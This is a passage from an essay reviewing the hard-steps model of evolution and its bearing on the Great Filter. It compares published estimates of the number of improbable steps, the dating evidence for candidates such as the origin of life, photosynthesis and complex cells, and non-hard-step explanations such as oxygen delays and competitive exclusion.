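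Dates are also little help in distinguishing hard steps from moderately difficult ones. Suppose planets need only one step, with an expected wait of 5 billion years in a window of the same length. About 63 per cent succeed, after an average of 2.1 billion years. If only one planet in a trillion succeeded, the average for those that did would be 2.5 billion years. The difference is much smaller than the usual variation between planets, so one planet's history is little help in telling whether most planets pass the step or almost none do.

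This limits how much the model can help with the question of the Great Filter, because dates can suggest how many hard steps there were but not how hard they were. If there were four hard steps, each with an expected wait ten times the length of the window, about one planet in 240,000 would get through all four. If each expected wait were a million times the length of the window, the chance would be about 4 × 10⁻²⁶, and we should not expect a single success among all the stars in the visible universe. The first early filter would leave most of the silence unexplained and the second would explain all of it, yet the fossil record would look practically the same in both cases.

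### Steps that leave no trace in the count

The number *n* excludes two kinds of step. One is easy steps, which usually take a short time and use up little of the window, so there could have been hundreds of them without affecting the estimate. An innovation can be vital to our existence and seem momentous to a biologist, yet still be easy in this sense.

Try-once steps are more important for the Great Filter because they can be very improbable. If only one planet in a million formed with the right amount of water, and the rest could never correct it, there would be a million times fewer civilisations, but the evolutionary dates on the remaining planets would be the same. The same would be true of a test halfway through a planet's history, as long as it took little time. The early filter could therefore be far larger than the hard steps alone would make it.

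Delay steps cause a different problem. They do affect the dates, and anyone who overlooks them will count too many hard steps. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, adds up all the periods in which the next step could not yet happen, for instance because oxygen was still building up. If these come to a total of Δ, the random part of the process has only *L* − Δ to work with, and the last step falls on average at

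(*nL* + Δ) / (*n* + 1)

Watson puts humans 80 per cent of the way through a window of about 5.7 billion years. The best fit is four hard steps if there were no delays, but between two and three, including the emergence of humans, if delays took up 1.5 billion years. Hanson argues in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that even if there was only one hard step, Carter's reasoning still applies to the part of the window that remains after the delays.

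Carter argues in his 2007 paper that letting the rates change over time would not be worth the trouble, because any improvement would be small compared with the random scatter. That seems reasonable for gradual changes, but it is less convincing if a rate was zero for a billion years and then jumped. Such a jump amounts to a delay, and Watson's figures show that delays can reduce the number of hard steps by a third or more.

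The basic model also assumes that life never loses a step once it has made it. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extend the model to include disasters that undo earlier steps. If disasters are frequent, life will probably lose its earlier steps during a long gap before the next one, so the planets where life completes every step will tend to be those where the steps came in quick succession.

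Watson calls the model a "toy" and admits that there is no obvious reason why evolution should consist of a few hard steps with everything else easy. One partial defence is that the average waits for different steps could span many orders of magnitude, so that most would be either much shorter or much longer than the window.

### How many hard steps?

If humans arrived at the average time for a successful planet, then *nL*/(*n* + 1) has passed and *L*/(*n* + 1) remains. The ratio of the first to the second is *n*, so the best guess for the number of hard steps is the time that has passed divided by the time left.

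Carter's original figures were 4 billion years elapsed and 6 billion remaining. The ratio of elapsed to remaining time is below one, but his argument requires at least one hard step, so he concluded that there had been one or two. The chance of completing all the hard steps within the first 40 per cent of the window is 16 per cent with two steps, 6 per cent with three and 1 per cent with five.

The filter can be large even if *n*, the number of hard steps, is low. Carter noted that a single step could leave us alone in the galaxy if its expected wait were more than ten billion times the sun's lifetime.

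The result surprised Carter, who had expected several tens of hard steps. The fossil record seemed to show steady progress towards humans, with something important happening every hundred million years or so. The placenta, for example, seemed hard to evolve because it had appeared on only one side of the Wallace line, the boundary between the animals of Asia and those of Australasia.

Carter proposed two explanations. Earth might become uninhabitable long before the sun runs out of hydrogen, which would allow more hard steps. Or most of the apparent milestones might have been unnecessary for civilisation. For example, there is no obvious reason why an egg-laying animal could not have founded one. He preferred the second explanation in 1983, but later climate models supported the first.

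By 2007, Carter accepted that Earth might have only about a billion years left. He now put *n* between four and eight, with a best fit of five if life began on Earth. If it began on Mars and reached Earth on a meteorite, there would have been time for one more hard step, making six. He thought two steps would be the better estimate if Earth had two billion years or more left.

In *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life* (2008), Watson also assumed that about a billion years remained, but arrived at a best guess of four hard steps and a maximum below ten. Much of the difference from Carter comes from their starting dates. Carter counted from the formation of Earth, nearly five billion years ago, while Watson counted from about four billion years ago, around the end of a period of heavy asteroid impacts. McCabe and Lucas used the same window as Watson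 and also found four steps, using only the date of human arrival.

Waltham tested which values of *n* are compatible with the date of our arrival. For each value, he calculated the probability that intelligence would appear at a date at least as unusual as ours, 4 billion years into a window of 5 billion, and rejected the value if that probability was below one in twenty. Three or four steps fitted best, but every value from one to sixteen passed. By the same test, Carter's 1983 figures would have allowed up to four steps, so his limit of two was stricter than the evidence required.

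| Estimate | Time passed (Gyr) | Time left (Gyr) | Number of hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter, 1983 | 4 | 6 | 1 or 2 |
| Carter, 2007 | nearly 5 | about 1 | 4 to 8, best 5 or 6 |
| Watson, 2008 | about 4 | about 1 | below 10, best 4 |
| Waltham, 2017 | 4 | 1 | 1 to 16, best 3 or 4 |
| Watson, 2025, with 1.5 Gyr of delays | 4.6 | 1.1 | 2 or 3 |

Other writers started from biology and listed the innovations that looked necessary and improbable. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed ten in 1986. Hanson's 1998 example had about nine, and the 2021 model by Hanson and colleagues uses six.

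The number of hard steps on a list depends partly on how finely someone divides the history of life. Mills and colleagues merged overlapping steps in the published lists, for example by treating sexual reproduction as part of the origin of complex cells. This reduced Barrow and Tipler's ten steps to nine and Carter's six to four.

Timing estimates and lists of hard steps from biology can be checked against each other, because a proposed set of steps should have plausible dates as well as the right number of members. Carter credits Hanson with suggesting that the model should fit the intermediate steps as well as the last one. Extra dates may not narrow the estimated number of steps by much. When Waltham assumed that the origin of life was the first hard step and added an estimate of its date, the range shrank only from 1–16 steps to 1–12.

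## When the candidate steps happened

In the hard-steps model, the gaps between steps and the time left after the last step are all equal on average. Checking Earth's history against this requires a list of candidate steps and a date for each.

Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of candidate steps. All eight included the origin of life and *Homo sapiens*. Six included complex cells, five included oxygen-producing photosynthesis, and four included animals. Some writers count sexual reproduction as a separate step.

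### Fossils, isotopes and molecular clocks

The dates come from three kinds of evidence. A fossil shows that a group existed when the surrounding rock formed, but it gives only a minimum age for the group, because nobody is likely to find the first member.

Chemical traces also give minimum ages for life. Living things take up carbon-12 more readily than the heavier carbon-13, so ancient carbon with unusually little carbon-13 may be a remnant of life. Some nonbiological processes can leave similar traces.

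Molecular clocks estimate when branches of the tree of life split, using genetic differences that build up between species over time. Researchers use a few branches with known fossil dates to estimate how fast the genes changed, then calculate when the other branches split. This method can date events that left no fossils. But *DPANN Archaea and CPR Bacteria* points out that microbes have left few fossils for calibration, and that their genes change at uneven rates. *An estimate of the deepest branches of the tree of life* describes two very different dates for the last common ancestor of all living things. A clock based on one set of 381 genes gave a date between 3.6 and 4.2 Ga, while one based only on the genes for the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machinery, gave about 7 Ga, long before Earth existed.

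### The origin of life

According to *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025), the collision that formed the Moon sterilised Earth about 4.51 Ga, and another huge impact did so some 40 million years later. Zircon crystals are evidence of liquid water by 4.404 Ga. The oldest undisputed fossils, which are of microbes, were found in Western Australia and date from 3.465 Ga.

Older evidence is harder to interpret. Greenland rocks from 3.7 Ga contain carbon with little carbon-13 and shapes that resemble stromatolites, the layered mounds that some microbes build. In *Role of stellar physics in regulating the critical steps for life*, Lingam and Loeb (2018) accept this as the earliest robust evidence of life, but they are less sure about possible microfossils from before 3.8 Ga and carbon inside a zircon from 4.1 Ga.

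Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, used a molecular clock to date the most recent organism from which all living cells descend. They studied five pairs of genes that had duplicated before that organism lived. Both copies went through the same later splits between species, so the team could use the same fossil date twice. They estimate that the organism lived about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion, and also give a more cautious range of 3.94 to 4.52 billion.

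Some earlier studies had ruled out such an old date because they assumed that asteroids had sterilised Earth between 3.9 and 3.7 Ga. Moody and colleagues did not make this assumption, because the evidence for that bombardment comes from craters on the Moon and its interpretation is in dispute. They used the formation of the Moon as their upper limit.

This ancestor was not the first living thing. Moody and colleagues estimate that it had about 2,600 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria, and an early defence against viruses. If they are right about its age, life began within roughly 200 million years of the first known water. If life is only as old as the Greenland rocks, it could have taken 700 million years to begin.

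### Oxygen-producing photosynthesis

Cyanobacteria were the only microbes to evolve oxygen-producing photosynthesis. Their oldest accepted fossils date from about 1.9 Ga, but oxygen began building up in the air before then. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* dates the start of that build-up to between 2.32 and 2.22 Ga, so oxygen-producing photosynthesis must be at least that old.

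Oxygen-producing photosynthesis could be much older. Some chemical traces in rocks suggest that oxygen was present up to 600 million years before its lasting rise. *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* reports that many proteins that use oxygen may have evolved between 3.33 and 2.85 Ga, although some of the earliest oxygen might not have come from living things.

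Molecular clock estimates for cyanobacteria differ by several hundred million years. *Dating the Bacterial Tree of Life Based on Ancient Symbiosis* places the first oxygen-producing cyanobacteria between 3.0 and 2.5 Ga, while *Stochastic Character Mapping, Bayesian Model Selection, and Biosynthetic Pathways Shed New Light* puts the common ancestor of living cyanobacteria at about 3.18 Ga. In the review *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, Westall (2025) notes that some clocks give dates of 3.5 to 3.2 Ga, but that most of the geological evidence points to 3.2 to 2.8 Ga.

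Lingam and Loeb used 2.7 Ga, which they describe as the average of the two extreme estimates, 3.8 and 1.9 Ga. That average is actually 2.85 Ga, but they also cite several studies that favour 2.7 Ga or later. Carter used 3.5 Ga in 2007, which now looks too early. Stromatolites of that age are poor evidence for oxygen, because microbes that don't produce oxygen can build them, and some may have formed without life.

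### Complex cells and sex

Eukaryotes are organisms with complex cells, which have a nucleus and usually mitochondria, the descendants of bacteria that came to live inside another microbe. *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes* dates the oldest clear fossils to about 1.75 Ga. Mills and colleagues are more cautious and choose fossils from 1.67 to 1.63 Ga. Disputed claims go back as far as 2.8 Ga.

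Even the accepted fossils may belong to side branches that died out. The oldest fossils that clearly belong to the surviving group are only 1.03 to 1.06 billion years old, so the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes might have lived long before or long after the first fossils. Molecular clocks favour an early date. *Environmental phylogenetics* estimates about 1.78 billion years ago, or 2.05 billion if a disputed red alga fossil is real.

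In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay and colleagues date that common ancestor to between 1.80 and 1.67 Ga. They estimate that the lineage of the host in the merger split from its closest known relatives between 3.05 and 2.79 Ga, and that the mitochondrial lineage split from its closest known relatives between 2.37 and 2.13 Ga. They conclude that the host had evolved a nucleus and much of its other machinery before it acquired mitochondria.

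The dates of these splits could change if someone finds closer relatives of either partner. A reply, *Eukaryogenesis*, accepts that the sequence may be right but objects that Kay and colleagues draw too many conclusions from one type of analysis. If Kay and colleagues are right, complex cells may have taken about a billion years to assemble. This is a problem for the hard-steps model, which needs a single date for each step, because the process would have lasted longer than the average gap between candidate steps.

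Sex is even harder to date. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite fossil red algae from 1.2 Ga as the first firm evidence. Red algae belong to the surviving group of eukaryotes, whose oldest secure fossils Mills and colleagues place at 1.06 Ga at most, so the fossils may be a little younger than 1.2 Ga. But sex is probably older than either date, because the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes seems to have reproduced sexually. It may have arisen along with the complex cell, in which case it has no separate date to test.

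### Animals and humans

Animals certainly existed before 0.54 Ga. Lingam and Loeb describe evidence from 0.64 Ga as inconclusive, but molecular clocks suggest that the last common ancestor of animals lived about 0.8 Ga or earlier. Extinct's *beyond rocks vs clocks* traces the current dispute to a 1996 clock study and reports that palaeontologists still disagree about whether animals had a long history before their first fossils. The mismatch between fossils and clocks may arise because groups that become very large tend to have diversified unusually fast at first, and this early burst of change can make some clocks overestimate a group's age.

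It hardly matters whether we date human intelligence from the first *Homo sapiens* or from the earliest artwork, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues date to about 80,000 years ago. Both are very recent on a scale of billions of years.

The table gives all dates in billions of years ago.

| Candidate | Oldest secure evidence | Older, disputed evidence | Molecular clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 3.47 (microfossils) | 3.7 to 4.1 (carbon isotopes) | before about 4.2 (range 4.09 to 4.33) |
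| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | 2.3 (oxygen in the air) | 2.7 to 2.9 (chemical traces, stromatolites) | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Complex cells | 1.65 to 1.75 (fossils) | 2.1 to 2.8 (fossils, chemical traces) | 1.67 to 2.05 |
| Sexual reproduction | 1.05 to 1.2 (fossil red algae) | | 1.7 or earlier, if it arose with complex cells |
| Animals | 0.54 (fossils) | 0.64 (possible traces) | 0.8 or earlier |
| Human intelligence | 0.0003 (fossils) | | |

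### Gaps of about a billion years

Mills and colleagues tested the spacing of five candidate steps, leaving out sex and using only the least controversial evidence. The average gap was 0.84 billion years. The shortest was between 0.5 and 0.6 billion years and the longest between 1.1 and 1.4 billion, depending on which fossils they counted as the first eukaryotes. They accept that this spacing looks like what the hard-steps model predicts, but they think it has another cause.

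Hanson gives this more weight, arguing in *Life Without Hard Steps?* that without hard steps it would be a "remarkable coincidence" for the typical gap to be about as long as the time Earth has left.

But the average gap doesn't show whether the steps were evenly spaced, because it depends only on the first date, the last date and the number of steps between them. Life's oldest secure traces are about 3.4 billion years old, and five candidates have four gaps, so the average is about 0.84 billion years wherever the middle three fall. With nine candidates over the same period, it would be 0.42 billion years. The average's resemblance to the billion years remaining therefore depends partly on how many events someone puts on the list.

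The variation between gaps is more informative, but it depends on disputed dates. Carter's six steps were the origin of life, which he left undated, cyanobacteria at 3.5 Ga, complex cells at about 2.5 Ga, sex at 1.2 Ga, animals at 0.6 Ga and humans now. He reported gaps of 0.6 to 1.3 billion years, with an average of about 0.8 billion. He also noted that complex cells were known for certain only from 1.8 Ga. If they arose then, the gaps would be 1.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 billion years.

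Carter found further support in the four geological eons of Earth's history. Two lasted about twice as long as the other two, which seemed to count against even spacing, so he suggested that each long eon contained two hard steps and each short one contained one, which again made six. This makes the spacing more even, but only because he chose the number of steps in each eon to fit its length.

### Too many early steps

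Watson started from a list that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry made in 1995 for a different purpose. It described eight major transitions in how living things store and pass on information. Watson treated seven of them as possible hard steps: the first protocells, chromosomes, simple cells with a genetic code, complex cells, sex, organisms with many specialised cells, and human language.

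The early steps were too close together to fit well with a total of seven hard steps. In the version McCabe and Lucas tested, the first three steps happened within half a billion years of the start of the habitable window, and the fourth came 1.6 billion years later. Assuming seven hard steps, they calculated how likely each one was to have happened by its estimated date. A result near 50 per cent would put the step in the middle of its expected range. The result for the third step was only 3 per cent.

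Watson addressed this by counting the first three transitions as one hard step, the origin of simple cells. With five steps instead of seven, the results were 41, 70, 50, 27 and 33 per cent, all well within the normal range.

This is reasonable, because protocells and chromosomes left no datable traces of their own, and the model allows some necessary steps to be easy. But Watson changed the list after seeing that it did not fit, so the better fit is weaker evidence than it would have been if he had started with five.

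McCabe and Lucas found that the seven-step version also fits the record if the steps began about 6 Ga. Earth did not exist then, so life would have had to begin elsewhere in the galaxy and travel here, which they consider possible. Disasters that undo earlier steps could also explain crowding, as in Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall's extended model. Because the model can be adjusted in so many ways, only a very uneven record would count strongly against it.

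### Dropping sex and adding photosynthesis

Lingam and Loeb used a score that McCabe and Lucas introduced to compare lists of candidate steps. For each step, they calculated the model's probability that it would have happened by its actual date. They then combined the differences between these probabilities and 0.5 and divided by the number of steps, so a perfect score is zero.

Their first list replaced sex with the origin of plastids, the structures that plants and algae use for photosynthesis, and scored 0.068. Their second list had oxygen-producing photosynthesis instead of plastids and scored 0.029. They considered the second list about twice as accurate as the first. A six-step list that included the spread of life onto land scored 0.069.

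The table below applies the same formula to four lists. It uses their dates for life (3.7 Ga), photosynthesis (2.7 Ga), complex cells (1.8 Ga) and animals (0.8 Ga), along with 1.2 Ga for sex. The window runs from 4.5 Ga to a billion years from now.

| Candidate steps | Score |
|---|---|
| Life, complex cells, sex, animals, humans | 0.076 |
| The same without sex | 0.053 |
| The same without sex, but with photosynthesis | 0.029 |
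| All six | 0.056 |

Removing sex from the list of steps improves the fit, and adding photosynthesis improves it further by filling the long gap between the first life and complex cells. But the second improvement depends on when photosynthesis began. If it began 3.2 billion years ago, the third list's score rises from 0.029 to 0.043.

Using the score to choose between lists has a more basic problem. If five hard steps really had occurred at random on a planet, each probability in the formula would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the typical score would be about 0.13. All the lists in the table do better than that, so their scores give no reason to prefer one to another. A very low score means only that the steps are more evenly spaced than they would usually be by chance.

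### How even the record should be

The steps on the best-scoring list are in fact much too evenly spaced for a random process. They divide the 5.5-billion-year window into six pieces of 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0 billion years. If *n* hard steps fall at random in a window of length *L*, the chance that every piece is at least *g* long is

(1 − (*n* + 1)*g*/*L*)*ⁿ*

With five steps and a shortest piece of 0.8, the probability is about one in 30,000. On most planets with five hard steps, at least one gap would be much shorter than the others.

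This doesn't show that the steps were easy. The most likely explanation is that Lingam and Loeb chose them partly for their spacing. They say they first calculated that five steps should be about 0.9 billion years apart, then looked for five important events with roughly that spacing. Date estimates for photosynthesis spanned almost two billion years, so it was easy to find one that fitted.

The result is less extreme for the five candidates that Mills and colleagues used. With the same window and their secure dates, every piece is at least about half a billion years long, which would happen by chance about 2 per cent of the time. With older dates from molecular clocks, such as 4.2 Ga for life, 3.2 Ga for photosynthesis, 1.8 Ga for complex cells and 0.8 Ga for animals, the shortest piece is 0.3 billion years, and about one planet in seven would have a record at least that even. Switching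 from fossil to clock dates alone therefore makes a suspiciously regular history fairly ordinary for five hard steps.

The early date for life is not a serious problem for the model either. If the window opened at 4.5 Ga and there were five hard steps, the first would happen within 0.3 billion years about a quarter of the time.

A fairer test would use a list of steps chosen on biological grounds before anyone looked at the dates. The seven transitions Watson originally used come closest to this, and they fitted the model badly. But Maynard Smith and Szathmáry never meant them as a list of what intelligence requires, and Mills and colleagues call using them that way a category error. Their poor fit is therefore only weak evidence against the model. The lists that replaced them fitted well, but that is also only weak evidence in the model's favor.

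## Explanations of the timing that need no improbable steps

The dates of life's main innovations are compatible with a few hard steps, but other histories could have produced similar dates. Mills and colleagues propose one in which none of the steps was improbable. They argue that an innovation can look unique even if it was fairly easy, and that conditions on the early Earth, especially the lack of oxygen, delayed each step. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a disproof of it.

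### What a single origin can show

Lists of hard steps usually begin with innovations that seem to have happened only once. Barrow and Tipler made this a requirement, because a truly improbable event is very unlikely to happen twice on the same planet. Image-forming eyes don't qualify, since they evolved perhaps forty times.

Barrow and Tipler also saw that a trait might look unique because every other lineage that had it died out. To guard against this, they accepted only traits that depend on many genes, which should leave traces in a lineage's descendants even if the trait itself disappears. But this doesn't help if the lineage leaves no descendants.

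The single origin of complex cells is also weaker evidence that the step was difficult than it seems. Suppose that complex cells arise at a constant average rate, and that every origin leaves descendants we would recognise. The oldest secure fossils of complex cells are about 1.7 billion years old. If the average wait were 200 million years, we should expect eight or nine more origins since then, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 5,000. If the average wait were 600 million years, that chance would be about 6 per cent. So even if complex cells did arise only once, this suggests only that the average wait was more than about half a billion years. Such a step could still be easy in a habitable window of more than five billion years.

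Mills and colleagues question the assumptions behind this calculation too. Other origins may have left no trace, or the first may have prevented any others.

### Rivals that died out

The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued in 2006 that many innovations look unique only because the evidence of other origins has disappeared. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, he reviewed 23 innovations that biologists had thought unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, and 55 that had evolved more than once. Live Science reports that most of the supposedly unique innovations were more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones were much younger. Vermeij's explanation, as given in the review *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation*, is that the older an innovation is, the more likely gaps in the fossil record are to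 hide its other origins.

Vermeij also studied innovations that evolved several times in the more recent past, such as the tooth-like structure that some sea snails have on their shells and use to attack prey. Mills and colleagues report that between half and three-quarters of the groups with such innovations and a fossil record had five or fewer species. Groups that small can easily die out, and a billion years later there might be no trace of them.

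The ages of the innovations are not strong evidence by themselves. About 85 per cent of the history of life took place more than half a billion years ago, so most innovations spread evenly through that history would be ancient even if each had happened only once. The small snail groups are better evidence because they show that a successful innovation does not always lead to a large and lasting group.

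The living amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* is more direct evidence. The plastids of plants and algae descend from a cyanobacterium that another cell took in more than a billion years ago. Delaye, Valadez-Cano and Pérez-Zamorano (2016), in *How Really Ancient Is Paulinella Chromatophora?*, describe how *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures from a different group of cyanobacteria. Biologists had thought that cells stopped turning captured bacteria into permanent parts of themselves after mitochondria and plastids formed.

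The review *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles* dates this capture to about 90 to 140 million years ago. The captured bacterium has since lost around two-thirds of its genes, and about sixty have moved into the amoeba's nucleus. It divides in step with the amoeba, which supplies it with proteins. By most standards it has become an organelle, a working part of the cell.

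Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues think that if those three had lived a billion years ago and died out, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised them as a second origin of plastids. They suggest that some early fossils of complex cells may come from separate mergers between microbes, which produced lineages that died out.

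*Paulinella* is good evidence that acquiring plastids was not a hard step. If the average wait were 100 billion years, the chance of a second capture within a billion years of the first would be 1 per cent. This counts against the first of Lingam and Loeb's lists, which included plastids. But *Paulinella*'s ancestor was already a complex cell when it captured the bacterium, so its success is weak evidence of how easily complex cells could arise from simpler ones.

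### First comers that kept others out

An innovation could also be easy and still happen only once if the first lineage to make it used up the resources that any newcomer would need. Charles Darwin suggested in a letter that this is why life no longer starts from scratch, since any suitable matter would now be "instantly devoured or absorbed".

Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, tested a version of this idea on the ability to use light for energy, which evolved twice in very different forms. One form uses chlorophyll and related pigments in a large cluster of proteins. The other uses a single small protein containing one molecule of the pigment retinal. Each time the retinal protein absorbs a particle of light, it pumps one proton across the cell's membrane, which stores energy. The chlorophyll system typically pumps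 two to four protons for each particle, but its core is at least five times heavier.

Burnetti and colleagues modelled how much energy each system could deliver for its weight at different levels of light. The chlorophyll system did better in dim light and the retinal system in bright light. The two were equal at just under 5 per cent of full equatorial sunlight, roughly the level above which retinal becomes unusually common in the real ocean. A third system would probably start out less efficient than both, and organisms using it would be outcompeted before it could improve.

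Burnetti and colleagues suggest that retinal systems came first. These can provide energy but cannot power the conversion of carbon dioxide into living material. Chlorophyll systems can do both, so even an inefficient early one could have offered a new ability, which may be why retinal systems did not keep them out.

The model convincingly explains why we should not expect a third system today. Burnetti and colleagues suggest that the same kind of competition might explain the single origins of life and of complex cells, but they did not model either. Their result also does not suggest that *oxygen-producing* photosynthesis evolves easily. Watson explains that this process needs two kinds of chlorophyll system working together and a special catalyst for splitting water. Only cyanobacteria evolved the combination, and the plants and algae that use it got it from cyanobacteria.

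Successful organisms can also destroy the conditions that allowed them to arise, which the astrobiologist Dirk Schulze-Makuch and the biochemist William Bains call "pulling up the ladder". Life probably began when the air had no oxygen. Once photosynthesis added oxygen to the air, life could continue but might no longer have been able to start again.

Mills and colleagues apply these explanations to all five of their candidate steps:

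- Life may have started ten or more times, with only one line surviving.
- The first cyanobacteria may have outcompeted any other microbes that were beginning to produce oxygen.
- Other complex cells may have existed and died out.
- At least four other groups evolved complex bodies with many cells, although only animals have cells that can swallow other cells.
- Several human-like species may have evolved, with *Homo sapiens* driving the others to extinction.

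These are possibilities, and the evidence for them is uneven. They also don't explain why the first origin took so long, because a species can prevent a second origin only once it is established. No technological species was around to hold back the dinosaurs, unless one vanished without leaving a trace we can recognise. Mills and colleagues need the second part of their argument to explain the late dates.

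### Waiting for oxygen

Carter saw no reason for a long delay before intelligent life, but geologists can think of several, and the best known is oxygen.

For roughly the first half of Earth's history, the air contained less than 0.001 per cent of today's oxygen. The level rose permanently between about 2.4 and 2.2 Ga. It then stayed well below today's for more than a billion years, most likely at a few per cent of it, though some estimates are much lower. It settled near its modern level only around 0.42 to 0.40 Ga.

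Mills and colleagues compare this history with how much oxygen each form of life needs. The table lists their estimates, as percentages of today's oxygen level, next to the dates of the earliest secure fossils.

| Step | Oxygen needed | When the air had enough | Earliest secure fossils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001 to 0.4% | by about 2.2 Ga | 1.65 to 1.75 Ga |
| Animals | perhaps 0.1 to 1% | disputed; between about 2.2 Ga and shortly before animals appeared | 0.54 Ga |
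| Humans | 53 to 59% | 0.42 to 0.40 Ga | 0.0003 Ga |

The estimate of how much oxygen humans need is based on the air at the highest permanent settlements. Technology may need even more, because open fires need about 88 per cent of today's oxygen level.

The limit for animals is the least certain. In one set of experiments, researchers evolved clusters of yeast cells under different amounts of oxygen. The clusters grew much larger with no oxygen or with 72 per cent of today's level, but stayed closer to their original size at 27 per cent. A little oxygen might therefore have been worse for large bodies than none. But the ancestors of animals probably had beating hairs that could move water and oxygen around. Yeast lacks these hairs, so the comparison may not hold.

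Oxygen can't explain the timing of the first two steps on the list, because life and photosynthesis both began without it. Life couldn't begin until there were oceans, and perhaps not until the largest asteroid impacts had stopped. Photosynthesis may not have been possible until the sea cooled. Some chemical evidence suggests that the early ocean was hotter than 70°C, about the limit for modern cyanobacteria, but many climate models put it below 40°C. Mills and colleagues suggest that, if the ocean was that cool, a shortage of land or fresh water could have delayed photosynthesis instead.

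The case that low oxygen delayed evolution is strongest for humans. Nothing like us could have lived on Earth for the first 90 per cent of its history, so Carter was wrong to treat all that time as available for human evolution. Complex cells could not have appeared in their modern form much before 2.2 billion years ago either.

But the steps did not follow immediately once there was enough oxygen. The first securely identified fossils of complex cells come about half a billion years later, although molecular clocks allow a shorter gap. Humans appeared some 400 million years after the air became suitable for them. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall add that, for hundreds of millions of years, some animals have been large enough to carry a human-sized brain.

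We would expect delays of this length if the steps took a few hundred million years on average, which would make them easy on a planet like Earth. But much harder steps could also have happened this quickly by luck. So oxygen explains why complex cells and humans did not appear earlier, but it does not show whether they were likely to appear at all once oxygen was available.

### Was the rise of oxygen itself a matter of luck?

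Carter considered the late rise of oxygen in 2007. The first of his two replies was that it would reduce the number of hard steps without necessarily removing them all. If Earth became suitable for animals about a billion years ago and will stay suitable for another billion, about half of that period has passed, which brings the estimate back to one or two hard steps, as in Carter's original paper.

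Carter's second and preferred reply was that oxygen rose because of a hard step. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, but the decay of dead organisms uses up most of it. Oxygen can build up if dead organisms are buried before they decay, as happened with the plants that became coal. Following the palaeontologist J. William Schopf, Carter suggested that sexual reproduction increased this burial by speeding up evolution, which produced many new kinds of organisms, including some that buried more carbon. If sex was a hard step, the late rise of oxygen would be a result of it and not a separate explanation for the timing.

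The dates do not fit this version well. Sex probably arose by about 1.7 Ga, but oxygen did not settle near its modern level until about 1.3 billion years later. Mills and colleagues also point to models in which, once photosynthesis exists, ordinary chemical and geological processes raise oxygen in stages without any further biological breakthrough.

Carter's reply works better if the hard step was oxygen-producing photosynthesis. Without it, the air would have had almost no oxygen, so if it took extraordinary luck to evolve, every later step that needed oxygen depended on that luck. But this supports only one hard step, not five or six. It also leaves open whether oxygen-producing photosynthesis was hard to evolve or whether the first cyanobacteria kept out later competitors.

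Watson combines the two views by treating photosynthesis and complex cells as hard steps that each set off slow changes in the whole planet. For around the first half a billion years, iron, volcanic gases and other substances used up the oxygen from photosynthesis. Complex cells took more than a billion years to give rise to algae and fungi, which may have formed lichen-like partnerships and spread over the land. These partnerships could have broken down rock in ways that removed carbon dioxide from the air, causing ice ages that helped animals evolve. The later part of this chain is uncertain, because the break-up of a supercontinent might have caused the ice ages instead.

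Even if no biological step was hard, the planet itself may have been unusual. Mills and colleagues accept that on some worlds oxygen might never build up, or might do so only shortly before life dies out. The outcome could depend on the planet's size, composition or distance from its star, all largely fixed when it forms. Meeting these conditions would be a set of try-once steps, which could make up a large early filter without any hard steps. On other worlds oxygen might rise faster than it did here, and nobody knows whether Earth was quick, slow or typical.

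### Hanson's coincidence

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepts that each major step might have had to wait for suitable conditions, because we don't know enough to rule this out. But he objects that such delays do not explain why the gaps between the steps are about as long as the time Earth has left.

This is a fair criticism, but the coincidence is not very surprising. The average gap between Mills and colleagues' five candidates is 0.84 billion years, and Earth probably has 1.0 to 1.9 billion years left. The sun will run out of hydrogen in its core in five billion years. If the time left could equally well have been anything from zero to five billion years, the chance of it falling within a factor of two of 0.84 billion years would be about one in four. The match means even less because the average gap also depends on which events are chosen.

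A broader coincidence is harder to dismiss. If slow geological changes determined when humans could appear, those changes happened to take about as long as the sun allows, though they could have taken a tenth as long or ten times as long. The same problem affects another explanation that Watson mentions, in which evolution needed many easy innovations, one after another. Forty innovations that took an average of 100 million years each would take 4 billion years, give or take about 0.6 billion. That would explain why humans arrived so late, but not why the total was just short of the sun's limit.

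Carter's own reasoning may explain the timing. If the time oxygen takes to build up varies enormously from planet to planet, and on most planets is longer than the habitable window, observers would exist only where oxygen built up fast enough. On many of those planets, it would do so by only a modest margin. Humans would then appear late in Earth's history without needing any biological luck, but planets like Earth would be rare, and the early filter would be large.

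Hanson's other objection is that if Mills and colleagues are right that intelligent life is a fairly predictable result on Earth-like planets, something else must explain why we see no civilizations expanding through space. He points out that they would need a very large try-once step, and that if it did not come before our present stage, it would have to come after. They don't discuss this possibility, which leaves a gap in their account of the silence but doesn't count against their account of Earth's history.

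### Why complex cells may still have been hard

The complex cell may be the best biological candidate for a truly improbable step. The host that took in the mitochondrion's ancestor belonged to a group of microbes called archaea, but as Watson notes, biologists don't agree on how the rest of the cell developed. No living lineage preserves the intermediate stages.

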